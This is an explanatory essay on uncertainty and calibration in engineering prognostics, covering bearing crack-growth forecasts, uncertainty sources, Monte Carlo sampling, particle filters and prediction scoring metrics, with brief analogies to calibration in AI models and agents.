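# Calibrated uncertainty in safety-critical AI predictions: lessons from prognostics engineering

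## What is prognostics, and what makes a failure prediction calibrated?

Prognostics is the branch of engineering that predicts when a machine or one of its parts will stop doing its job. Engineers use it on helicopter gearboxes, wind turbines, pneumatic valves, composite structures and other things that wear or crack. They usually estimate remaining useful life (RUL), the operating time left before a unit reaches a defined failure threshold, which is the level of damage at which it counts as failed or no longer fit for use. Chiachío, Chiachío, Sankararaman and colleagues (2015), in *Emerging Design Solutions in Structural Health Monitoring Systems*, stress that engineers repeat this estimate as new measurements come in, and that each estimate depends on how they expect the machine to be used from then on.

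Nobody can know an RUL exactly, so an estimate needs a measure of its uncertainty. A crew that reads "400 hours" will plan differently if the true figure almost always falls between 350 and 450 than if it can fall anywhere between 50 and 900. *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou, 2025) found that a significant portion of the machine-learning papers it reviewed gave no measure of uncertainty.

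### One bearing, from vibration to repair

ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), the international standard on prognostics, divides the monitoring of a machine into five phases. Detection finds a deviation from normal. Diagnosis identifies the fault and its cause. Prognosis estimates how the fault will progress, and from that the time to failure and the risk. The last two phases are recommending action and conducting post-mortems. Diagnosis uses existing data, but prognosis also requires assumptions about the future, such as the loads the machine will carry.

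A gearbox bearing in a wind turbine shows how the phases connect. The bearing supports a fast-turning shaft on rolling elements that run between an inner and an outer steel ring. A crack in the inner ring can grow until the ring splits, or until it sheds enough metal to ruin the rest of the gearbox. Technicians cannot see the ring while the turbine runs, so they monitor it with a vibration sensor mounted close by.

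*Processing for Improved Spectral Analysis*, by Bechhoefer, Van Hecke and He, describes a 2-megawatt turbine whose monitoring system recorded six seconds of vibration every ten minutes. The shaft turned about 31 times a second. Given the bearing's geometry, a flaw on the inner ring would produce 9.46 impacts per turn, or about 292 a second, while a flaw on the outer ring would produce about 208 a second. Engineers detect a fault when vibration energy rises over time, and diagnose it from the frequency where the rise occurs. In this turbine the energy rose at the inner-ring frequency, and an inspection later found the inner ring cracked.

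A well-studied record from another turbine, of 2.2 megawatts, illustrates the step to prognosis. In *Contending Remaining Useful Life Algorithms*, Bechhoefer and Dubé list four inputs that any remaining useful life (RUL) calculation needs: the part's present health, the threshold at which maintenance becomes appropriate, the future load, and a model of how the damage grows. For health, they combined several vibration measures into one index. A normal bearing scores about 0.1, and a score of 1 means that maintenance is due, not that the bearing will break. The RUL is the number of hours until the index reaches 1.

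For damage growth they assumed that the index rises in proportion to the length of the crack, and they borrowed equations from fracture mechanics. One of these amounts to exponential growth. If *a* is the present index and *r* its rise per hour, then

RUL = (*a* / *r*) × ln(1 / *a*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the index is 0.5 and is rising by 0.001 an hour. The equation gives 500 × ln 2, or about 347 hours. A straight-line extrapolation would give 500 hours, because it ignores that a longer crack grows faster.

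*Gearbox bearing crack growth prognostics and uncertainty quantification with physics-informed machine learning* (De Florio, Appleby and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same record ended. The index stayed low at first and began to climb with the high loads of a winter storm (1,000 hours before the end in this account, about 700 in Bechhoefer and Dubé's). With 400 hours to go, it averaged 0.5. When the average passed 1, the operators inspected the gearbox with a borescope, a thin camera, and found the crack.

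To see how good a prediction would have been at the 400-hour mark, Bechhoefer and Dubé tried three crack-growth models, which differ mainly in how strongly growth speeds up with crack length. The models predicted 360, 429 and 463 hours. Bechhoefer and Dubé report errors of 10%, 7% and 16%, which assumes a true figure of 400 hours, although the same passage also gives it as 420. Either way, the choice of growth model alone changed the prediction by about 100 hours, and it is only one of several sources of uncertainty.

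A maintenance manager can often make a sound decision despite an error of that size. Bechhoefer and Dubé also describe a helicopter bearing with an estimated RUL of 83 hours, on an aircraft due for a routine inspection in 30 hours. The manager schedules the replacement for that inspection, when the aircraft will be on the ground anyway. This decision doesn't require an exact RUL, but it does require a high enough probability that the bearing will last another 30 hours.

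### Thresholds, failure records and hazard

ISO distinguishes between the value a measurement reaches when a machine actually fails, which engineers learn from past failures, and the lower value at which operators shut the machine down to prevent worse damage. In practice, a machine usually counts as failed once the measurement reaches the lower value. Alert levels are normally lower still, to leave time to arrange maintenance.

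Some studies use one of these definitions to record failure and another to predict it. *Prognosis of a Wind Turbine Gearbox Bearing Using Supervised Machine Learning* (Elasha, Shanbr and colleagues, 2019) used 50 days of vibration data from a 2-megawatt turbine. It took the last moment of running as the time of failure, but predicted that time by extending the vibration trend to a preset threshold. Part of any reported error could therefore come from the difference between the two definitions rather than from the forecast.

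Records like these, from units that operators ran until they failed, are called run-to-failure data. They are scarce because, as Chiachío and colleagues point out, owners do not let expensive or critical machines run to failure. Engineers often fill the gap by aging parts artificially in the laboratory. Bechhoefer and Dubé estimate that a learned fault classifier for the drivetrain of one light helicopter, the Bell 407, would need at least 552 training cases, and that planting all those faults on purpose is not practical. They instead test statistically whether a part still looks normal, which requires only data from healthy parts.

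The hazard rate is the probability that a unit that has survived so far will fail in the next hour (or flight, or cycle). Bechhoefer and Dubé give rough hazard rates for a critical aviation part of less than one in a million per hour as designed, and perhaps one in a thousand once it is damaged. If those rates held steady for 400 hours, a part that was working at the start would have at most a 0.04% chance of failing if it was undamaged and about a 33% chance if it was damaged.

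### Fleet averages and single units

Salinas-Camus and colleagues distinguish corrective maintenance, which begins after a fault appears, from preventive maintenance, which follows a schedule that designers typically set in advance. Predictive maintenance uses a forecast for each unit.

Replacement schedules are based on fleet statistics. A standard one for bearings is the basic rating life, L10, which the trade magazine Wind Systems (2026) explains as the number of revolutions that a bearing has a 90% probability of surviving. One bearing in ten should fail sooner, but L10 can't be used to identify which one. De Florio and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a type of crack common in wind turbine gearboxes split the inner ring after as little as 5% to 20% of the rating life. A schedule based on L10 would replace such a bearing far too late, and a schedule short enough to catch it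 would scrap many sound ones. An earlier physics-based model of these cracks did not solve the problem because it predicted failure for the population of gearboxes, not for individual ones.

Forecasts for single units can also be wrong. Chiachío and colleagues note that a late prediction can lead to a failure and an early one to unnecessary maintenance. An operator who schedules maintenance by forecast instead of by timetable therefore needs to know how often the forecasts are wrong and by how much.

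### Calibration, discrimination, coverage and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the bearings it gives a 10% chance of failing within a month do fail in that time. Discrimination is the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. A forecaster can have either without the other. In the invented example below, three forecasters each assess the same 100 bearings, ten of which fail within the month.

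| Forecaster | Stated chance of failure | Bearings | Failures | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Well informed | 2% | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| | 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Alarmist | 10% | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| | 40% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| | 90% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The base-rate forecaster knows only that one bearing in ten fails, and gives every bearing a 10% chance of failure. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a crew with time to open only ten gearboxes decide which ones to open. The crew would have to pick at random and would find one failing bearing on average. If it followed the well-informed forecaster instead, it would open the ten gearboxes marked 50% and find five on average. L10 is a base-rate forecast in this sense because it is the same for every bearing of a given type under the same load, even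 if exactly one in ten fails before its rating life.

The alarmist ranks the bearings in the same order as the well-informed forecaster, so both are equally useful for choosing which ones to inspect. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen failed bearing had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. It is 81% for both forecasters and 50%, the same as chance, for the base rate. But the alarmist's probabilities add up to 30 expected failures, and only ten happened. An operator who weighs the cost of a repair against those probabilities will replace many good bearings.

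Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so the failure of one bearing given a 10% chance of failing doesn't show that the forecasts are miscalibrated. The groups also have to be fairly large. Five failures among ten bearings would be unsurprising for any true failure rate between about 20% and 80%, so the row marked 50% is weak evidence by itself. When failures are rare, most groups of high-risk cases will contain about ten cases or fewer.

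An RUL is a length of time, so engineers often express their uncertainty about it as an interval. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, and for 90% intervals it should be close to 90%. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. An interval wide enough to include the lifetimes of 90% of the fleet has the right coverage but, like a forecast that only repeats the base rate, is of little use for scheduling maintenance. A good forecaster gives the narrowest intervals that still achieve the stated coverage.

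Learned models can easily produce narrow intervals that miss the true value. Wang tested one model on the XJTU-SY dataset, which records bearings over their full lives, and found that the model's original intervals contained the true value only 48% of the time. Wang then applied conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from a model's past errors on held-out cases. The new intervals were wider and contained the true value 94% of the time. Wang argues that the extra width corrects severe overconfidence and is not only a loss of sharpness, which seems right because the original intervals were narrower than the model's accuracy justified.

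In a preprint of *Gearbox Bearing Crack Growth Prognostics with Physics-Informed Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, De Florio, Appleby and colleagues (2025) trained 100 versions of a model on a quarter of the wind turbine bearing's record and used the spread of the predictions as the interval. Even the 99.7% interval missed the reference answer by at least seven hours. The versions differed only in their random starting weights and in artificial noise added to the data. They shared the same quarter of the record and the same crack-growth equation, so the spread could not reflect uncertainty about either. A single miss does not measure coverage, but calibrated 99.7% intervals should miss only about three times in 1,000.

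### The comparison with AI, and the main reservation

Users of clinical alarms, language models and AI agents face a similar problem. Serious failures are rare, the signals that might warn of them are indirect, and people act on the resulting predictions. The same definitions apply. A language model that gave every answer 80% confidence, and got 80% of them right, would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

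It is much less clear that the methods carry over. According to ISO, the first step of a prognosis is to define an end point, and a prognosis is effective only to the degree that the faults deteriorate in known and well-understood ways. A cracked ring meets both conditions. Some AI errors, such as code that fails its tests, have an equally definite end point. But a misleading summary may not count as an error to every reader. It also need not have passed through earlier damage that a monitor could have tracked, and there is no equation for its growth.

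A purely learned predictor has no crack-growth equation, which could matter a great deal. In their preprint, De Florio and colleagues compared RUL errors with and without the equation, again using a quarter of the record. The error was about 54 hours with the equation at full weight and about 597 hours without it. The comparison is biased toward the equation, because the "true" answer was the model's own fit to the complete record with the equation at full weight, but the difference is still large.

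Even for bearings, though, researchers can disagree about which "known physics" to use. Bechhoefer and Dubé concluded that a linear elastic model best described the growth of this crack. De Florio and colleagues used the same data but rejected that model because it would have given very little warning. They chose Head's theory, which had produced the least accurate of the three predictions at the 400-hour mark in the earlier paper.

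## Where does the uncertainty in a failure prediction come from?

The disagreement over crack-growth theories accounts for only part of the uncertainty about the wind turbine bearing. Its vibration index was also noisy, and nobody could know the wind speed hundreds of hours ahead. *Uncertainty in Prognostics and Systems Health Management* (Sankararaman and Goebel, 2015) sorts the sources of uncertainty by where they enter the calculation: the machine's present state, its future use, the model of its damage, or the method that combines them.

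### Sources and tasks

Engineers are uncertain about a machine's present state because they usually have to infer damage from sensor readings. The readings contain noise, and the software that turns vibration into a health index adds more error. Better sensors and estimation methods reduce this uncertainty.

Future uncertainty is uncertainty about the load, the weather and how people will use the machine before it fails. Sankararaman and Goebel consider it the most important source. For example, no one could have predicted the winter storm in the turbine's record from earlier vibration readings.

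Model uncertainty includes uncertainty about the form of the damage equation, its parameters and the definition of failure. The choice among three growth models for the turbine bearing was an example.

Prediction-method uncertainty comes from the computation itself. Even with a perfect description of the other sources of uncertainty, an engineer would usually have to approximate their combined effect, for example with a limited number of random samples.

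Later researchers added a fifth source, past uncertainty, which *Uncertainty in Aircraft Turbofan Engine Prognostics on the C-MAPSS Dataset* (Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou, 2024) traces to manufacturing, assembly and material quality. A hidden flaw in a new part could also count as uncertainty about its present state, but the separate category is useful because it suggests a different remedy, inspecting parts before they enter service. In *Uncertainty Management for Past State Prognostic Uncertainties in Aerospace Structures* (2025), Leinarts planted defects in carbon-fiber laminates, scanned the laminates with ultrasound, and grouped them by internal structure before fatigue testing. Predictions that drew on structurally similar specimens were significantly more accurate than conventional ones.

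Sankararaman and Goebel also divide the work on uncertainty into four tasks. Representation means choosing a mathematical framework, usually probability, and deciding how to interpret it. Quantification means describing each source of uncertainty, for example by giving a range of possible loads. Propagation combines those descriptions into a distribution for the remaining useful life (RUL). Management means acting on the result, either by reducing the source that contributes most or by changing how the operator uses the machine. Sankararaman and Goebel complain that many papers use "management" to mean quantification or propagation, and that few deal with management itself.

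### Fleet uncertainty and unit uncertainty

To show what failure tests can reveal, Sankararaman and Goebel use ten illustrative failure times for nominally identical parts: 100, 105, 98, 110, 92, 97, 85, 120, 93 and 101. The mean is 100.1 and the standard deviation is 9.87. Their 95% confidence interval for the fleet's mean life is 93.98 to 106.22. They use the normal distribution's multiplier, 1.96, although their formula calls for the t distribution, which allows for the small sample. The t multiplier, 2.26, gives an interval of about 93.0 to 107.2.

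Both intervals are about the average, and half of the ten parts failed outside the one that Sankararaman and Goebel give. An interval for the next part has to include the scatter between parts as well as the uncertainty about the mean:

100.1 ± 2.26 × 9.87 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 77 to 124

This interval is more than three times as wide, and further testing would hardly narrow it. If engineers tested 1,000 parts and found the same standard deviation, they would know the mean to within about 0.6 time units, but the next part could still easily fail 19 units early or late.

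Because of this difference, *Uncertainty Representation and Interpretation in Model-based Prognostics Algorithms based on Kalman Filter* (Celaya, Saxena and Goebel, 2012) warns engineers against tuning an algorithm until the spread of the remaining useful life (RUL) itself looks small, since that spread is supposed to represent real uncertainty. They can legitimately reduce the variance of an estimate, such as the estimated mean.

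All these intervals also depend on the assumption that failure times follow a bell curve, which is hard to confirm with ten observations. If the assumption is wrong, the intervals still narrow as data accumulate, and Sankararaman and Goebel warn that this narrowing can mislead.

The lifetimes of real parts can vary much more than those of the ten in the example. In *Robust Prognostics for Composite Structures Facing Unforeseen Impacts*, Salinas-Camus, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2025) put eleven glass-fiber specimens of the same design under the same repeated load. The first failed after 66,822 cycles and the last after 157,758. The standard deviation of their lifetimes is about 31% of the mean, compared with 10% for the ten parts in the example. The researchers struck two more specimens with projectiles during the test, and these failed sooner than any of the eleven, after 64,313 and 44,758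 cycles.

Suppose a part from the ten-unit fleet is still running at time 95. Seven of the ten lasted that long, and they had between 2 and 25 time units left. The fleet data give this same range for every survivor. An engineer with a sensor on one part can ask how damaged that part is and how long it will last under the load it will carry.

When predicting the failure of a single part, Sankararaman and Goebel hold that variability across specimens is spurious and that engineers must not consider it. This seems too strong as practical advice. The sensor data describe one part, but engineers often have to learn the damage equation and the failure threshold from other parts, so variability across those parts can add uncertainty about the model.

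### Chance and ignorance

Engineers usually divide uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that would remain however much anyone learned, as with the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce.

Sankararaman and Goebel argue that this division suits a batch of parts on a test bench but not a single part in service. The ten failure times vary from part to part, so a probability can describe how often parts of that type fail by a given time. A monitored bearing has one crack with one definite length. Engineers don't know the length, but it isn't random, so any probability they give it expresses a degree of belief, which is the Bayesian, or subjective, reading of probability. If that is the only reading that fits a monitored unit, all the uncertainty about the unit is ignorance,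 and the usual division doesn't apply to it.

Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou also object on practical grounds that "ignorance" covers both the machine's present health and its future load. An engineer who learns that ignorance is the main problem still doesn't know whether the remedy is a better sensor, a firmer operating schedule or a different model. Listing uncertainties by source makes that choice easier.

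There is still a good case for keeping the usual division between chance and ignorance, because it separates uncertainty that more effort could reduce from uncertainty that it couldn't, which a list of sources doesn't do. A better sensor can narrow the estimate of a crack's length, but no sensor on the gearbox can measure next winter's gusts. Whether the gusts are truly random or only unpredictable makes little difference to someone with a maintenance budget. Goebel's own earlier paper with Celaya and Saxena used the division, with manufacturing variation as an example of chance and modeling errors as an example of ignorance.

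The usual division has also been used more in practice. As of 2024, Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou knew of no real case where anyone had applied the list of five sources. They sketched how it could work for a simple statistical model with a few damage stages, but found it hard to apply to deep neural networks, whose parameters have no physical meaning.

Chance and ignorance are also hard to separate in learned models. Salinas-Camus and colleagues cite a finding from classification tasks that estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.99. The most workable approach is probably to list the sources of uncertainty and then ask how much of each anyone could realistically remove.

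Operators can check whether an engineer's probabilities for many bearings are calibrated, even if those probabilities are interpreted as degrees of belief.

### Why the bell curve is a bad default

Sankararaman and Goebel use a very simple damage model to show how uncertain inputs affect an RUL. Let *x*(*k*) be the health of a part at step *k*. Then

*x*(*k* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*k*) + *b*

where *a* represents the load and *b* is a model parameter. The part fails when its health first drops below a threshold, and the RUL is the number of steps until then.

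Suppose *b* is 0, health starts at 1, and the part fails below 0.5. Health after *n* steps is then *a*ⁿ, which crosses 0.5 at exactly *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*a*). A smaller *a* means a heavier load.

| *a* | Health lost per step | Exact crossing | First whole step below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3% | 22.8 | 23 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 34.3 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69.0 | 69 |

The three values of *a* are evenly spaced, but compared with the middle case, the heavier load shortens the life by about 12 steps and the lighter load lengthens it by about 35. Symmetric uncertainty about the load therefore produces lopsided uncertainty about the RUL. The average of the three lives is about 42 steps, while an engineer who used the average load would predict 34.

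A bell curve would be a poor fit here. If *a* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.97 and 0.99, the mean life is about 38 steps and the standard deviation about 12. A bell curve with those values gives an 11% chance of failure before 22.8 steps, although failure that early is impossible in this example. It also gives only about half the true probability of a life longer than 60 steps.

The problem remains even if the load is known exactly and the only uncertain quantity, the starting health, follows a bell curve. With *b* at 0, the RUL depends on the logarithm of the starting health, and the logarithm of a bell-shaped quantity is not bell-shaped. The RUL is sure to follow a bell curve only when every input does and the RUL is a weighted sum of those inputs. The failure threshold generally prevents the RUL from being such a sum, even when the damage equation is linear. Sankararaman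 and Goebel conclude that engineers must compute the shape of the distribution from its sources rather than assume it.

The shape of the predicted distribution can also change as failure approaches. *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?* (Sankararaman and Goebel, 2013) shows predictions of when a drone's battery will run down. Close to the end, the most likely time was almost the earliest possible one, so a symmetric curve would have put much of its probability on times before the battery could run down. In another battery example, the assumptions about future load produced a distribution with several peaks. The mean of such a distribution can fall between two peaks, at a time when failure is unlikely.

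### Propagating the uncertainty by Monte Carlo sampling

Since a formula for the distribution rarely exists, engineers often compute it by simulation. Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation in Prognosis* (2013), treat the RUL as a function of the present state, the future loads and the model errors. Monte Carlo sampling evaluates that function many times with random inputs:

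1. Draw a present state at random from the distribution that describes it.
2. Draw a future load, and values for any uncertain model errors, parameters or thresholds.
3. Run the damage equation forward until health crosses the threshold, and record how long that took.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The recorded lives approximate the distribution of the RUL.

If 4,900 of 5,000 simulated parts last until the next inspection, a maintenance manager can estimate that the real part has a 98% chance of doing so.

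Sankararaman and Goebel (2015) applied this method to the same damage equation with wider uncertainty. Health started at about 975 with a standard deviation of 50, and the threshold was about 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The load factor *a* could fall anywhere from 0.990 to 0.993, and *b* anywhere from −0.005 to 0. The distribution of lives from 5,000 samples was centered on roughly 350 seconds and did not match any standard curve.

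They then estimated how much each input contributed to the variance of the RUL, a technique called global sensitivity analysis. The load factor accounted for 92% by itself, the starting health for 2.5%, and *b* for about 0.01%. With the other inputs at their averages in the equation, moving *a* across its range changes the life from about 295 to 422 seconds, while an error of one standard deviation in the starting health changes it by only about 6 seconds. A firmer operating plan could therefore reduce the uncertainty in this forecast far more than a better health sensor would. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the example and could be reversed for a machine with a steady, well-known load.

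The published figures for the threshold are 1.5% alone and 9.6% with interactions. A direct calculation from the same inputs gives about 9% for the threshold alone and 88% for the load. Sankararaman and Goebel used 1,000 samples in each loop of the analysis, so sampling error, a form of prediction-method uncertainty, may explain the difference.

Sampling error matters most for rare events. If the true chance of failure before the next inspection is one in 10,000, a run of 5,000 samples will probably contain no such failure. Importance sampling reduces this error by drawing more samples from the region of interest and then correcting for the oversampling. First-order reliability methods estimate the probability of failure by one chosen time by approximating the function with a straight line. Both methods are faster than brute-force sampling, but the straight-line approximation introduces an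 error of its own.

Random sampling also makes certification difficult. Sankararaman and Goebel point out that existing protocols require repeatable calculations, but sampling gives a slightly different answer each time.

### Estimating the present state with a particle filter

The first step of the Monte Carlo procedure requires a distribution for the present state. Engineers commonly get it from a filter, an algorithm that combines a damage model with each new sensor reading. The Kalman filter does this for linear models with bell-shaped errors. A particle filter represents the state by a large set of guesses, called particles, and also works when the model is nonlinear or the errors aren't bell-shaped.

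Suppose that the part in the simple example, which fails below 0.5, has been running for a while. To keep the arithmetic short, let there be only three particles, which put its health at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The filter then repeats a cycle:

1. **Predict.** Move each particle forward one step with the damage equation. With *a* at 0.98, the particles become 0.686, 0.735 and 0.784. A real filter normally adds some random model error here.
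2. **Weight.** Compare each particle with the new sensor reading. If the reading is 0.74 and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.03, the particles receive weights of about 13%, 65% and 22%.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles in proportion to those weights. Guesses that fit the reading multiply, and poor ones tend to disappear.

Because the readings come from one machine, the resulting distribution describes that machine. Salinas-Camus and colleagues consider this a main advantage of filters, since many other methods need modification to describe an individual machine.

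A particle filter can't forecast by itself because its weighting step needs a sensor reading, and no readings exist for the future. After the filter estimates the present state, the engineer has to run the damage equation forward without correction and supply the future loads separately. Studies that use particle filters for prognosis therefore pair them with a model of how damage grows.

In the example, much of the uncertainty would remain even if the filter determined the part's health exactly. With a health of 0.735, the part would last 13 steps if *a* were 0.97 and 39 steps if *a* were 0.99. If *a* were known to be 0.98 and only the health were uncertain, the predictions would range from 16 steps for the lowest particle to 23 for the highest.

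Celaya and colleagues concluded that, for the electronic components they studied, variance grows during the forecast because each step adds model error. They warned against reporting the filter's variance, or even the variance of the forecast health, as the uncertainty of the remaining useful life (RUL), because health and time to failure are different quantities, related nonlinearly through the failure threshold.

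### What carries over to learned models

Lin, Yan and Zio (2026), in *Recent advances in uncertainty analysis for prognostics and remaining useful life prediction*, sort current methods into statistical, learned and hybrid ones. A purely learned predictor often maps recent sensor readings directly to an RUL estimate. Such a predictor has no separate damage equation in which an engineer could vary the load, so the Monte Carlo procedure can't be used unchanged. Salinas-Camus and colleagues add that model uncertainty and prediction-method uncertainty merge into a single source in these predictors.

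The habit of listing sources separately carries over much better. For deep-learning RUL predictors, TV, Diksha and colleagues (2019) name three unavoidable sources: too few recorded failures, sensor noise, and future operating conditions that the model does not observe. Techniques that estimate uncertainty in a neural network's parameters do not address the third.

Suppose a network learned from many parts like the one in the example, a third of which went on to run at each of the three loads. Given a reading that puts a part's health at 0.735, the network can at best spread its prediction over roughly 13, 20 and 39 steps. If the operator has just assigned this part to heavy duty, the right answer is 13, but that decision isn't in the sensor data, so it can't affect the network's confidence. A confidence score computed from the present input can reflect at most an average over the futures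 in the training records. To do better, developers have to make the planned load an input or state which load the prediction assumes.

The same gap exists outside engineering. A hospital alarm may compute a patient's risk from today's measurements, but the outcome also depends on the treatment clinicians give tomorrow. An AI agent's confidence at the start of a long task can't account for the particular files, instructions and tool errors the agent will encounter. Its developers could at least report separately how reliably it assesses its current situation, how much its answers vary between repeated runs, and what conditions they assumed for the rest of the task.

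Assigning probabilities to those conditions is harder. A wind farm has weather records, while an AI agent given a new kind of task may have no comparable history. Even for machines, Sankararaman and Goebel acknowledge that analysts typically choose the statistics of future load subjectively, based on past experience and existing knowledge.

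## How is a failure prediction scored as the failure approaches?

Engineers update a forecast of remaining useful life (RUL) many times before a part fails. After the failure, they know how long the part had left at each update, so they can calculate each forecast's error. The average of these errors can be a misleading score, as the invented example below shows. A part fails at cycle 200, and two forecasters predict its RUL from cycle 100 onward.

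| Cycle | True RUL | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 104 |
| 125 | 75 | 55 | 83 |
| 150 | 50 | 42 | 70 |
| 175 | 25 | 21 | 65 |

Both forecasters are wrong by 18 cycles on average, but A's errors shrink as the failure approaches, while B's grow. A always predicts the failure too early. B always predicts it too late, and with 25 cycles left it still predicts 65.

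Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010) point out in *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance* that early predictions are harder, because they use less data and look further ahead, and that accuracy tends to matter more near the failure. A plain average of the errors ignores both differences because it weights every prediction equally.

### The end of useful predictions

Suppose a part will fail at cycle 200, and it takes 20 cycles to obtain and fit a replacement. A crew that starts after cycle 180 can't finish in time, so even a perfect forecast at cycle 190 comes too late for a replacement. Saxena and colleagues call this cutoff the end of useful predictions, the time after which no corrective action is possible before failure.

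At cycle 175, a crew that trusts A would start almost immediately, while one that trusts B would plan to start at cycle 220, 20 cycles after the failure.

The cutoff depends on the action. An operator who can't replace the part in time may still be able to shut the machine down, which takes much less notice.

### Four metrics that follow a forecast over time

Saxena and colleagues propose four metrics and apply them in order. The first tests whether a forecast is good enough, and the last measures how fast it improves. All four require the true failure time, so engineers can compute them only for units that have already failed. In the formulas below, *P* is the time of the first prediction, *E* is the true time of failure, *R* is the true RUL and *r* is the predicted RUL.

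**Prognostic horizon** is the warning time that remains when the forecast first becomes acceptable:

PH = *E* − *s*

where *s* is the time of the first prediction within ±*αE* of the true RUL. If *α* is 0.05, the prediction has to be within 10 cycles. A first achieves this at cycle 150, for a horizon of 50 cycles. B achieves it immediately, for a horizon of 100, and then drifts out of the band for good.

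Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2009), in *On Applying the Prognostic Performance Metrics*, discuss forecasts that leave the band and later return. A conservative scorer can count from the last time the forecast enters the band, but they recommend keeping the original definition, partly to encourage developers to find out why the forecast left. Both versions still give B a horizon of 100 and rank it above A, because B starts inside the band and never returns after leaving it. For a safety decision, it seems better to credit only a forecast that stays in the band until the end of useful predictions, as A does from cycle 150.

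**α-λ performance** tests the forecast at a chosen moment, with bounds that tighten as failure approaches. The moment is

*t* = *P* + *λ*(*E* − *P*)

and the forecast passes if (1 − *α*)*R* ≤ *r* ≤ (1 + *α*)*R*. With *λ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.2, the test falls at cycle 150. The true RUL is then 50, so the bounds are 40 and 60. A passes with 42 and B fails with 70.

If the forecast is a probability distribution, Saxena and colleagues require at least a share *β* of it to lie within the bounds. A forecast can therefore fail even if its center is exactly right. If the bounds are 40 and 60 cycles and *β* is 50%, a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of about 17 cycles fails because only 45% of its probability lies within the bounds. The prognostic horizon can use the same rule.

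**Relative accuracy** replaces the pass or fail with a number:

RA = 1 − |*R* − *r*| / *R*

A perfect forecast scores 1. If the forecast is a distribution, *r* is a central value such as the median. At cycle 150, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.60. At cycle 175, A still scores 0.84, while B falls to −0.60 because its error is larger than the RUL.

**Convergence** measures how quickly the error shrinks. Engineers plot the error *M* against time and find the center of mass (*x*, *y*) of the area under the curve, from the first prediction to the end of useful predictions:

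*x* = ½ Σ(*t*ᵢ₊₁² − *t*ᵢ²)*M*ᵢ / Σ(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ)*M*ᵢ

*y* = ½ Σ(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ)*M*ᵢ² / Σ(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ)*M*ᵢ

*C* = √((*x* − *P*)² + *y*²)

A lower *C* means faster convergence. Measured up to cycle 180, *C* is about 30 for A and 56 for B. But a forecaster who was always wrong by 2 cycles would score 40, worse than A, despite being more accurate at every point. Convergence is therefore useful only for comparing forecasts that have already passed the accuracy tests.

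The results depend heavily on the chosen parameters. Saxena and colleagues tie *λ* to the time a repair takes, *α* to the cost of the repair, and *β* to how much risk the operator can accept and how well the algorithm handles uncertainty.

### Penalizing late predictions more

The α-λ bounds in the example are equally wide for early and late errors. Goebel, Saxena and colleagues, in *Prognostic Performance Metrics*, suggest a wider margin on the early side, because predicting a failure too early usually costs less and is less dangerous than predicting it too late. An operator might accept a prediction of 30 to 55 cycles when the true RUL is 50.

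The 2008 prognostics data challenge, which used simulated aircraft engines from NASA, built this preference into its score. Let *d* be the predicted RUL minus the true RUL. In its usual form, the penalty for each engine is

exp(−*d*/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (*d* < 0)

exp(*d*/10) − 1 if it is late or exact (*d* ≥ 0)

and the total is the sum over all engines. A prediction 20 cycles early costs 3.7 points, and one 20 cycles late costs 6.4. At 50 cycles, the penalties are 46 and 147.

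Because the penalties grow exponentially, a few bad predictions can decide the ranking. One engine predicted 100 cycles late adds about 22,000 points, about as much as 3,400 engines predicted 20 cycles late. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much time was left before the failure. A prediction 20 cycles late gets the same penalty whether the engine has 150 cycles left, when there is time to correct the prediction, or 10.

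The score also gives forecasters a reason to report something other than the RUL they expect. If the true RUL is equally likely to be 40 or 60, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is about 47, not the mean of 50. That may suit an operator whose costs match the formula, but an operator with different costs would do better with the full distribution.

### Coverage, width and honest probabilities

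Coverage and sharpness are both easy to game when scored alone. A forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 1,000 cycles" will achieve nearly perfect coverage. Requiring exactly 90% coverage doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can give that answer nine times out of ten and one that is sure to miss the tenth time. A forecaster who gives a single number achieves perfect sharpness, since the interval has zero width, but will almost always miss.

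Salinas-Camus and colleagues compared three models and found that the widest intervals covered 97% of the true values and the narrowest only 17%. They averaged coverage over each engine's whole life, so a model's intervals can contain the true value for the first 90% of the record, miss it throughout the last 10%, and still have 90% coverage.

Their measure of width, the weighted spread of uncertainty, does take time into account:

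WSU = Σ (*t* − *t*₀) × [(*u*ₜ₊₁ + *u*ₜ)/2 − (*l*ₜ₊₁ + *l*ₜ)/2]

where *u* and *l* are the upper and lower ends of the interval and *t*₀ is the starting time. Each step's width counts in proportion to the time elapsed, since later forecasts have more data behind them. Suppose one forecaster's intervals are 40 cycles wide for the first 50 cycles and 10 wide for the next 50, and another's are the reverse. The average width is the same, but the second forecaster's WSU is nearly twice as high. A single-number forecast still gets a perfect WSU of zero, so the measure is meaningful only alongside coverage.

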